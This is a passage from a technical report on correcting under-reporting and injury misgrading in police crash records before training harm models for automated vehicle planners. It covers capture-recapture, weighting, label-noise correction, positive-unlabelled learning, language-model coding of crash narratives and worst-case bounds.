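Linkage finds cases that one list has and another lacks. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Let n₁₁ be the number on both lists, n₁₀ the number only on the first and n₀₁ the number only on the second. If being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other, the number on neither is

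n₀₀ = n₁₀ × n₀₁ / n₁₁

NHTSA's telephone survey offers a rare test of this formula, because it also asked about crashes that drivers had reported to nobody. The survey gave these shares of damage-only crashes:

| | Reported to insurer | Not reported to insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to police | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Not reported to police | 20.4% | 15.3% |

An analyst with only the police and insurance lists would not see the 15.3 per cent of crashes that are on neither. Of the crashes on the police list, 91 per cent are also on the insurer's. If the insurer knew about the same share of the crashes that the police missed, the 20.4 per cent on the insurer's list alone would be 91 per cent of that group. The whole group would then be 22.4 per cent, leaving 2.0 per cent on neither list, which matches the formula's result (5.8 × 20.4 / 58.4 = 2.0). The survey's figure of 15.3 per cent is more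 than seven times as high.

The estimate fails because the two lists depend on each other. Drivers told their insurers of 91 per cent of the crashes they reported to the police, but of only 57 per cent of those they did not. This is most likely because people report costly crashes to both and settle minor ones privately. In an invented example, 70 crashes are costly and 30 are minor. Drivers report 85 per cent of the costly crashes to the police and 95 per cent to an insurer. For minor crashes, the shares are 15 and 40 per cent. Within each type, reporting to the police and reporting to an insurer are independent.

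| | Costly crashes | Minor crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56.5 | 1.8 | 58.3 |
| Police only | 3.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Insurer only | 10.0 | 10.2 | 20.2 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 15.3 | 15.8 |

The last column is very close to the survey's results. The formula predicts 2.0 missing crashes instead of 15.8 when applied to all crashes together, but it gives the right answer for both costly and minor crashes when applied to each group separately. Analysts can therefore improve an estimate by first grouping similar cases, if both lists record what distinguishes the groups.

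Grouping does not help when one report directly causes the other. For example, Soltani and colleagues suggest that insurers' demands for a police report may increase the reporting of minor injuries to car occupants. It also cannot find a kind of crash that people never report, because such crashes appear in neither list.

Other errors, such as missed matches, push the estimate up. Suppose 100 people are on both lists and 50 are on each list alone, so the formula predicts 25 on neither. If linkage fails to match 20 of the 100, the analyst sees 80 people on both lists and 70 on each alone, and predicts 61 on neither. The number of people harmed is the same, but the estimated total rises from 225 to 281.

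People who do not belong on a list also inflate the estimate. In the New Jersey data, the formula would add about 130,000 people to the 262,338 known casualties. If half of those who appeared only in the police file were uninjured, it should add about 65,000.

Bhatti and colleagues decided against using capture–recapture for the Karachi highway because casualties did not all have the same chance of being on the hospital list. People injured far from the city were less likely to reach one of the five Karachi hospitals.

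### What a hospital record cannot validate

Hospital records are a good check on whether the police noticed a serious injury, but they cover only people who went to hospital. They don't show how many people treated bruises at home or walked away unhurt. Some people who die at the scene never reach a hospital either, so San Francisco added the medical examiner's files.

A medical record is also a poor test of a police grade if it measures something else. In British Columbia, the hospital standard was admission, which does not distinguish a night of observation from weeks in intensive care. Bowman and colleagues used the Revised Trauma Score, which ambulance crews calculate from vital signs such as blood pressure. They equated a score of 11 or 12, the top of the scale, with a police grade of B, C or O. By that standard, officers had overrated 83 per cent of the people they graded A.

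This probably exaggerates the officers' errors. A pedestrian with a broken fibula may have normal vital signs and a trauma score of 12, but federal guidance tells the officer to grade the injury A. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the trauma score is not a gold standard and has no established conversion to police grades. About 85 per cent of the matched pedestrians lacked either a trauma score or a usable police grade.

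The cause that a hospital records for an injury often depends on what the patient or ambulance crew said. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a car door and tells the nurse only that she fell, a search for collisions with motor vehicles may miss her. Hospital files seldom contain the crash location, and they cannot establish who was at fault.

The most important missing variable for a harm estimate like Geisslinger and colleagues' is delta-v. A matched police report may contain enough detail to estimate it, so linkage can correct the severity grades of people already in the police file. Linkage helps much less with people the police missed, because an analyst who adds these patients to the data knows how badly they were hurt but not how fast the car was going.

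## Correcting the estimate and bounding what remains

Linkage studies estimate how often the police record an injury of a given severity and how often they grade it correctly. A developer can use these rates to correct a harm model before training. Every correction relies on an assumption about people or injuries missing from the police records, so some uncertainty remains. The developer must decide how the AI system should handle it.

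### Weighting by the chance of being recorded

The simplest correction is the weighting that road-safety researchers already use for pedestrian risk curves. If the file captures cases of severity S with inputs x at a rate q(S, x), each such case gets the weight

w = 1 / q(S, x)

The weighted share of serious injuries at each speed then estimates H.

Accurate rates remove the bias. In the earlier pedestrian example, the police recorded every serious injury but only 25, 50, 80 and 100 per cent of other cases at the four speeds, and weights of 4, 2, 1.25 and 1 for those other cases restore the true H. But NHTSA publishes recording rates by severity, not by speed. An analyst who applied a single rate of 60 per cent to all the other cases would get this:

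| Car's speed | True H | H among recorded cases | H after weighting at one rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 30 km/h | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 50 km/h | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 70 km/h | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The weights lower every estimate but leave the curve too flat. A planner would still choose a 2 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian at 50 km/h (estimated risk 0.0032) over a 4 per cent chance at 30 km/h (0.0039), even though the slower path is safer under the true H.

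Weighting cannot correct for a kind of crash that is never recorded. When a kind of crash is recorded only rarely, a few cases carry most of the weight. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², so 100 cases with a weight of 1 and ten with a weight of 20 give about as much information as 22 equally weighted cases.

*Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022) compares three methods of adjusting injury estimates from a non-random sample of 6,271 vehicle occupants in crashes. Without adjustment, 9.9 per cent had a severe abdominal injury, with a 95 per cent interval from 9.2 to 10.7. The adjusted figures were 6.5, 6.7 and 7.6 per cent, and the widest interval ran from 1.9 to 13.3. Two methods gave a higher share for men than for women, but the third gave 3.6 per cent for men and 8.9 per cent for women. The adjustments probably moved the overall figure in the right direction,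 but they are too imprecise to compare the sexes.

Data from outside administrative records can make the weighting easier. *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022) estimates crash rates from sensors in the cars of participants in a US research programme, and uses a national travel survey to adjust for how they differ from other drivers. Sensors can register a crash that nobody reports, so the weights mainly have to correct for who took part.

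An analyst without outside recording rates may try to estimate the weights from the inputs in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which this correction yields a single answer. Among cases with the same inputs, the outcome must be unrelated to whether anyone recorded it, and every kind of case must have some chance of being recorded. The first condition fails when an officer skips the report because a pedestrian looks unhurt, since appearance is not among the inputs.

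Some questions cannot be answered from the records. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) considers whether something that makes people drive fast also makes them more likely to be responsible for a severe crash. If the data cover only severe crashes, both the cause and the outcome affect which drivers are recorded, so researchers cannot recover the causal effect.

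### Modelling the reporting process

An analyst can also assume a mathematical form for the missing cases and fit it to the recorded ones. Morando did this for rear-end crashes that injured nobody, using data from the US Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), a database of tow-away crashes.

The model assumes that delta-v in all such crashes follows an exponential distribution, so slow crashes are the most common. It also assumes that the chance of appearing in the database rises with delta-v along a logistic curve. The recorded crashes then have the distribution

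p(v | R = 1) = (1/k) × λe^(−λv) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − μ)/σ))

Here λ sets how quickly crashes become rarer as delta-v rises, μ is the delta-v at which the database captures half of crashes, and σ sets how gradually the capture rate rises. The constant k is the share of all cases that the database contains, so if it contains N cases, it is missing N × (1 − k)/k.

Morando fitted this model to 572 vehicles from 2022, which represent about 1.2 million after survey weighting. The estimates were λ = 0.12, μ = 12.2 km/h and σ = 1.30. They imply that about 77 per cent of vehicles, or 3.8 million, were missing from the database. Morando then drew delta-v values for the missing vehicles from the exponential distribution, favouring values that the database was likely to miss, and added them to the recorded ones. An analyst could use the completed data to fit an injury risk curve.

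A test on 250 simulated cases recovered the three true parameters, but the number of missing cases was very uncertain. Plausible fits implied between 229 and 1,111 missing cases, while the true parameters imply about 370. The range from the plausible fits means that 48 to 82 per cent of cases were missing. Morando gives this as 18 to 52 per cent, which is the share recorded.

The fit to real crashes appears far more certain than this. Its intervals for λ and μ are so narrow that both ends of each round to the same number, probably because the model multiplies each vehicle's contribution by its survey weight, which in effect treats 572 vehicles as 1.2 million.

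The 77 per cent also differs from the share missing from police records, because CISS leaves out crashes in which no vehicle needed towing. Morando cites a count of 2.2 million vehicles in police-reported crashes of this type. If the true total was 5.0 million, police reports missed about 56 per cent. That is close to the 60 per cent that Blincoe and colleagues estimated for all damage-only crashes, which is mildly encouraging. But Morando had no outside data on unreported rear-end crashes and advises caution until somebody validates the figure.

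The result depends heavily on the assumed exponential distribution. If crashes below 12.2 km/h were only half as common as the distribution implies, but twice as likely to enter the database, the recorded cases would look the same, yet the missing share would be roughly 60 per cent instead of 77. More CISS data could not distinguish the two possibilities, but a sample of cars with crash sensors could, because it would show how common slow crashes are.

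### Training with a known error matrix

For cases that are in the file with the wrong severity grade, a developer can build the grading errors into training. This requires the misclassification matrix, here called T, with entries T_ij = P(S* = j | S = i). In *forward correction*, the model predicts the true grades, and the training procedure converts them into the grades that the police would be expected to record:

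P(S* = j | x) = Σ_i P(S = i | x) × T_ij

Training compares this result with the recorded grades. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) proves that, for a broad class of training losses, this procedure has the same best model as training on correct grades if T has an inverse. Backward correction, which *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also describes, uses the inverse of T directly.

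With two grades, the correction reverses the earlier formula for the share of people graded A, P(A):

H = (P(A) − f) / (s − f)

Here s is again the chance that a serious injury gets an A, and f is the chance that any other case does. In Wisconsin, these were 59.4 and 8.6 per cent. In the earlier example, the A share at 50 km/h was 19.0 per cent, which the formula converts back to the true H of 0.21.

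The matrix must describe the same kind of data as the file. In the national tow-away data, s was 48 per cent and f was 2 per cent. If the analyst used those values on the Wisconsin example, H would be 0.18, 0.23, 0.37 and 0.61 at the four speeds instead of 0.03, 0.08, 0.21 and 0.43. The estimate at 10 km/h would be almost six times too high, and worse than the uncorrected estimate of 0.10.

A single matrix also fails when errors depend on the individual case. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) includes forward correction in tests on images whose labelling errors depended on the image. Forward correction's accuracy ranged from 89.7 to 67.1 per cent across five settings, but these tests do not show how well it would work on injury grades. For crash injuries, officers may miss a larger share of internal injuries in older people, so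 the analyst would need separate matrices by age, each estimated from enough linked cases.

### When only the positive cases are confirmed

Some records can confirm an injury but not its absence. A hospital scan may show that a driver has a ruptured spleen, but a driver without that diagnosis may be uninjured or may never have been scanned. *Positive-unlabelled learning* treats the second driver's condition as unknown instead of assuming no injury.

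Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey these methods. Let L = 1 for a confirmed serious injury. If every serious injury has the same chance c of confirmation, then

P(serious injury | x) = P(L = 1 | x) / c

A developer can train an ordinary model to predict confirmation and divide its output by c, the share of serious injuries that hospitals confirm. If the model predicts a 6 per cent chance of confirmation and c is 0.75, the estimated chance of serious injury is 8 per cent.

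The developer cannot determine c from the records alone, just as crime records alone are not enough to determine the reporting rate. They therefore need either an outside estimate of the true share or further assumptions.

The chance that a serious injury is confirmed may also vary. Suppose hospitals confirm 90 per cent of young drivers' serious injuries and 50 per cent of old drivers'. If the model predicts a 6 per cent chance of a confirmed serious injury for both a young driver and an old one, their true chances of serious injury are 6.7 and 12 per cent respectively. Using a 75 per cent confirmation rate for both would give 8 per cent for each. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) found that allowing for this kind of selection improved the trained models even when the researchers did not know how the selection worked.

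Bekker and Davis show that the model still ranks people correctly by true risk if the chance of confirmation rises with that risk, though a planner needs more than a correct ranking.

Comparing groups requires less information than finding the true share in each. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, estimate how many times more common a condition is in one group than in another. Their model is

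P(L = 1 | x, g) = P(condition | x) × c_g

where c_g is the chance of diagnosis in group g. Doubling the first factor and halving the second leaves the product unchanged, so the data cannot reveal either one's absolute level. But doubling the first factor doubles the condition's estimated frequency in every group, so the *ratio* between groups stays the same.

When applied to intimate partner violence among hospital patients, the method estimated a higher rate among unmarried patients, in line with earlier research. It assumes that people with the same symptoms have the same risk whatever their group. If the model fits noticeably worse than an unrestricted one, or predicts the wrong diagnosis rates within a group, at least one assumption is probably false. Passing both checks does not prove the assumptions. The method would be a poor way to compare pedestrians with drivers, because the same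 impact speed carries different risks for them.

These methods also assume that every confirmed case is real, so an A grade cannot serve as the label. Nearly two-thirds of the Wisconsin injuries graded A had a MAIS of only 1 or 2.

*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared many such algorithms and found that none was best on every dataset and measure. Many researchers had tuned their algorithms on data with confirmed negative cases, which a real user would not have. Performance also depends on where the unlabelled cases come from. If a tenth of the people in a file have a serious injury and hospitals confirm half of those injuries, only 5.3 per cent of the remaining people have one, whereas in a separate random sample the share would be 10 per cent. Algorithms designed for a separate sample did much worse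 on the people remaining in a single file unless they were adapted.

### What language models can recover from police narratives

Crash reports usually include a short narrative by the officer, which may mention facts that the coded fields omit. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) tested how well six language models could code six fields, including collision type and lighting, from the narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models' output matched the official code for 23 to 39 per cent of the values. Always choosing the most common code would have matched 76.5 per cent, and simple keyword rules matched 57 per cent.

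The models scored low mainly because they returned "unknown" for more than half of the values. When they gave a code, it matched the official one 88 to 95 per cent of the time. The narratives averaged only 35 words, and officers may leave out the light or road surface if the form has a field for it. The study compared the models only with the official codes, so it cannot show whether a model or the database was right when they disagreed.

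Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, coded 195,857 Texas narratives with Jev, a model that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of text. They checked its answers against 2,416 human judgements of the narratives. Its F1 score was 0.908, but it scored much lower on some facts, such as wrong-way driving (0.52) and not wearing a seat belt (0.45).

Jev's probabilities were also too high, averaging 4.8 per cent when the true rate was 2.7 per cent, so adding them up would overstate how often the facts occurred. Rafe and Das adjusted the probabilities using half of the human-labelled narratives and tested the adjustment on the other half, where it cut the calibration error from 0.023 to 0.007. More accurate models can still need this adjustment. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best F1 score, 0.967, but a calibration error of 0.028, while GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower F1 score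 of 0.885 and a calibration error of 0.003.

Recoding can correct some omissions. Texas's coded fields attribute 732 injury and fatal crashes a year to phone use, and the adjusted probabilities added an estimated 1,334. Human coders confirmed 90 per cent of the phone-use cases that the model found only in the narrative, but just 15 per cent of the seat-belt cases. They checked whether the narrative stated the fact, not whether it was true.

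Even a near-perfect search of crash narratives cannot recover facts that the officer left out. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched 5,018,079 Texas crash narratives from 2017 to 2025 for mentions of pregnancy. Their procedure found 99.9 per cent of the mentions, with almost no false alarms, and they estimated that 5,467 crashes had one. But the yearly count never exceeded 3.1 per cent of the number of pregnant drivers expected in crashes, based on birth statistics.

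Pregnancy was also mentioned selectively, with the odds of a mention 21.7 times as high when the driver had a recorded injury. Rafe and Das cite research finding that the pregnant occupant was not seriously injured in 82.9 per cent of crashes that caused a fetal death. The pregnancies in such crashes may therefore often be missing from the narratives.

Narratives can therefore improve the inputs to a harm estimate for crashes already in the file. They are less useful for severity, since an officer who did not know about a ruptured spleen could not have written about it. They cannot help with unreported crashes, which have no narratives.

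### Worst-case bounds

When no correction gives a trustworthy single number, an analyst can calculate the range of values consistent with the records. Let q be the share of people whom the police record, h the serious-injury share among them, and u the serious-injury share among everyone else. The overall share is

q × h + (1 − q) × u

In the US figures for 2019, q is 60 per cent and h is 3.6 per cent. The overall share is therefore 2.2 per cent if nobody outside the file had a serious injury (u = 0) and 42.2 per cent if everybody did (u = 1). Such ranges are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. More police reports of the same kind cannot narrow this range, because its width equals the missing share, 40 percentage points.

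If we make the modest assumption that unrecorded people are no more likely than recorded people to have a serious injury, both u and the overall share are at most 3.6 per cent. This narrows the range for the overall share to 2.2 to 3.6 per cent. Blincoe and colleagues estimate the overall share at 2.3 per cent, with u at only about 0.25 per cent.

This assumption holds exactly when police record serious injuries at least as often as they record people overall, so researchers can test it with linked data. In British Columbia, police reports covered only 48 per cent of hospitalised pedestrians. If police recorded 48 per cent of serious injuries but 60 per cent of people, the assumption would be false and the true share would be 4.5 per cent. Failed matches may explain the low pedestrian figure, but the figure is still a good reason to calculate the range separately for pedestrians. If linkage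 instead showed that police recorded at least 90 per cent of serious injuries, the upper limit would fall to 2.4 per cent.

Differences between record-keepers can narrow the range without this assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses this idea to train classifiers. Suppose a second police force covers similar crashes but records 90 per cent of the people involved, of whom 2.5 per cent have serious injuries. Its records alone imply a true share between 2.3 and 12.3 per cent. If the first force's crashes have the same true share, its upper limit falls from 42.2 to 12.3 per cent.

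These ranges assume the recorded grades are right. If grading errors mean h could be anywhere from 3.0 to 4.5 per cent, the range under the modest assumption widens to between 1.8 and 4.5 per cent.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes similar bounds for AI incident databases but leaves the calculation to future research. These databases probably miss most failures. If one captured 2 per cent of failures, the bounds on any share, such as the share that hurt somebody, would be 98 percentage points apart without assumptions about the missing cases. Such bounds would be useful only with strong assumptions or a better source of cases.

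### Using the interval in an objective

A developer can first check whether the system's preferred action changes within the range. Suppose a planner must again choose between a 4 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h and a 2 per cent chance at 50 km/h. Among recorded cases, H is 0.15 at the lower speed and 0.24 at the higher one. The developer knows that the police record every serious injury and between half and all of the other cases, and that the share of other cases recorded is no lower at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h. These are some of the possibilities:

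| Other cases recorded at 30 km/h | Other cases recorded at 50 km/h | Risk on slower path | Risk on faster path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.0061 | 0.0049 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0033 | 0.0028 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.0033 | 0.0041 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.0033 | 0.0049 |

Which path is safer depends on the reporting rates, so the developer cannot choose between them using the police file alone. If one path were safer in every row, the developer could use it without knowing the exact rates.

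A common approach is to give each path its highest plausible risk and choose the path with the lower value. Here the values are 0.0061 for the slower path and 0.0049 for the faster one, so the planner chooses the faster path. But both values are calculated as if the file were complete, so the planner makes the same choice as it would with uncorrected records. At the true rates in the earlier example, 50 and 80 per cent, the slower path is safer.

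Comparing the paths under the same assumptions works better. The slower path is at most 0.0012 riskier than the faster one (first row), while the faster path can be up to 0.0016 riskier than the slower one (last row). A planner using minimax regret chooses the path with the smaller maximum excess risk, which is the slower one.

The highest plausible value is more useful for checking a limit such as R_max. A path that stays under the limit at that value is acceptable under every assumption in the range. If the ranges are wide, though, a planner may reject nearly every path and stop the vehicle. Using the highest value to *rank* paths can also be unfair. If a cyclist and a driver face the same true harm but the records on cyclists are poorer, the cyclist's range may extend higher, and the planner will shift risk towards the driver. Neither Geisslinger and colleagues nor Li and Okhrin tested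 these choices.

Before training, the developer should set aside some linked cases for an audit. The developer must not also use these cases to estimate the weights or the error matrix, or the audit could repeat the same mistakes. Because one crash can injure several people, the developer should assign each whole crash to either training or the audit. The audit also needs to include hospital patients who are missing from the police records.

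Such an audit can require a lot of data. To measure a recording rate of about 90 per cent to within three percentage points, researchers need roughly 380 seriously injured people. If 2.3 per cent of people in injury crashes are seriously injured, a random sample would have to include nearly 17,000 people. Sampling from hospital admissions would require far fewer, but it would miss people who died at the scene.

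In health care, Obermeyer and colleagues have carried out such an audit and tested a correction with the algorithm's manufacturer. The test showed better predictions but did not show better patient outcomes after deployment.

Checking a driving system after deployment is slow because serious injuries are rare. Suppose the harm model predicts five serious injuries a year but eight occur. The 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate is about 3.5 to 16, so the excess could be due to chance. With 20 predicted and 32 observed, the interval is about 22 to 45, which excludes 20, so the model's prediction is probably too low. Developers can get larger counts by combining data from several years or fleets if the software and the recording rules have not changed much.

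Developers should re-estimate the error matrix when recording rules change, without waiting for more injuries. After Wisconsin changed its definition of an A injury, officers gave an A to more of the serious injuries, so a developer who kept using the old matrix would have overestimated H by about 19 per cent.
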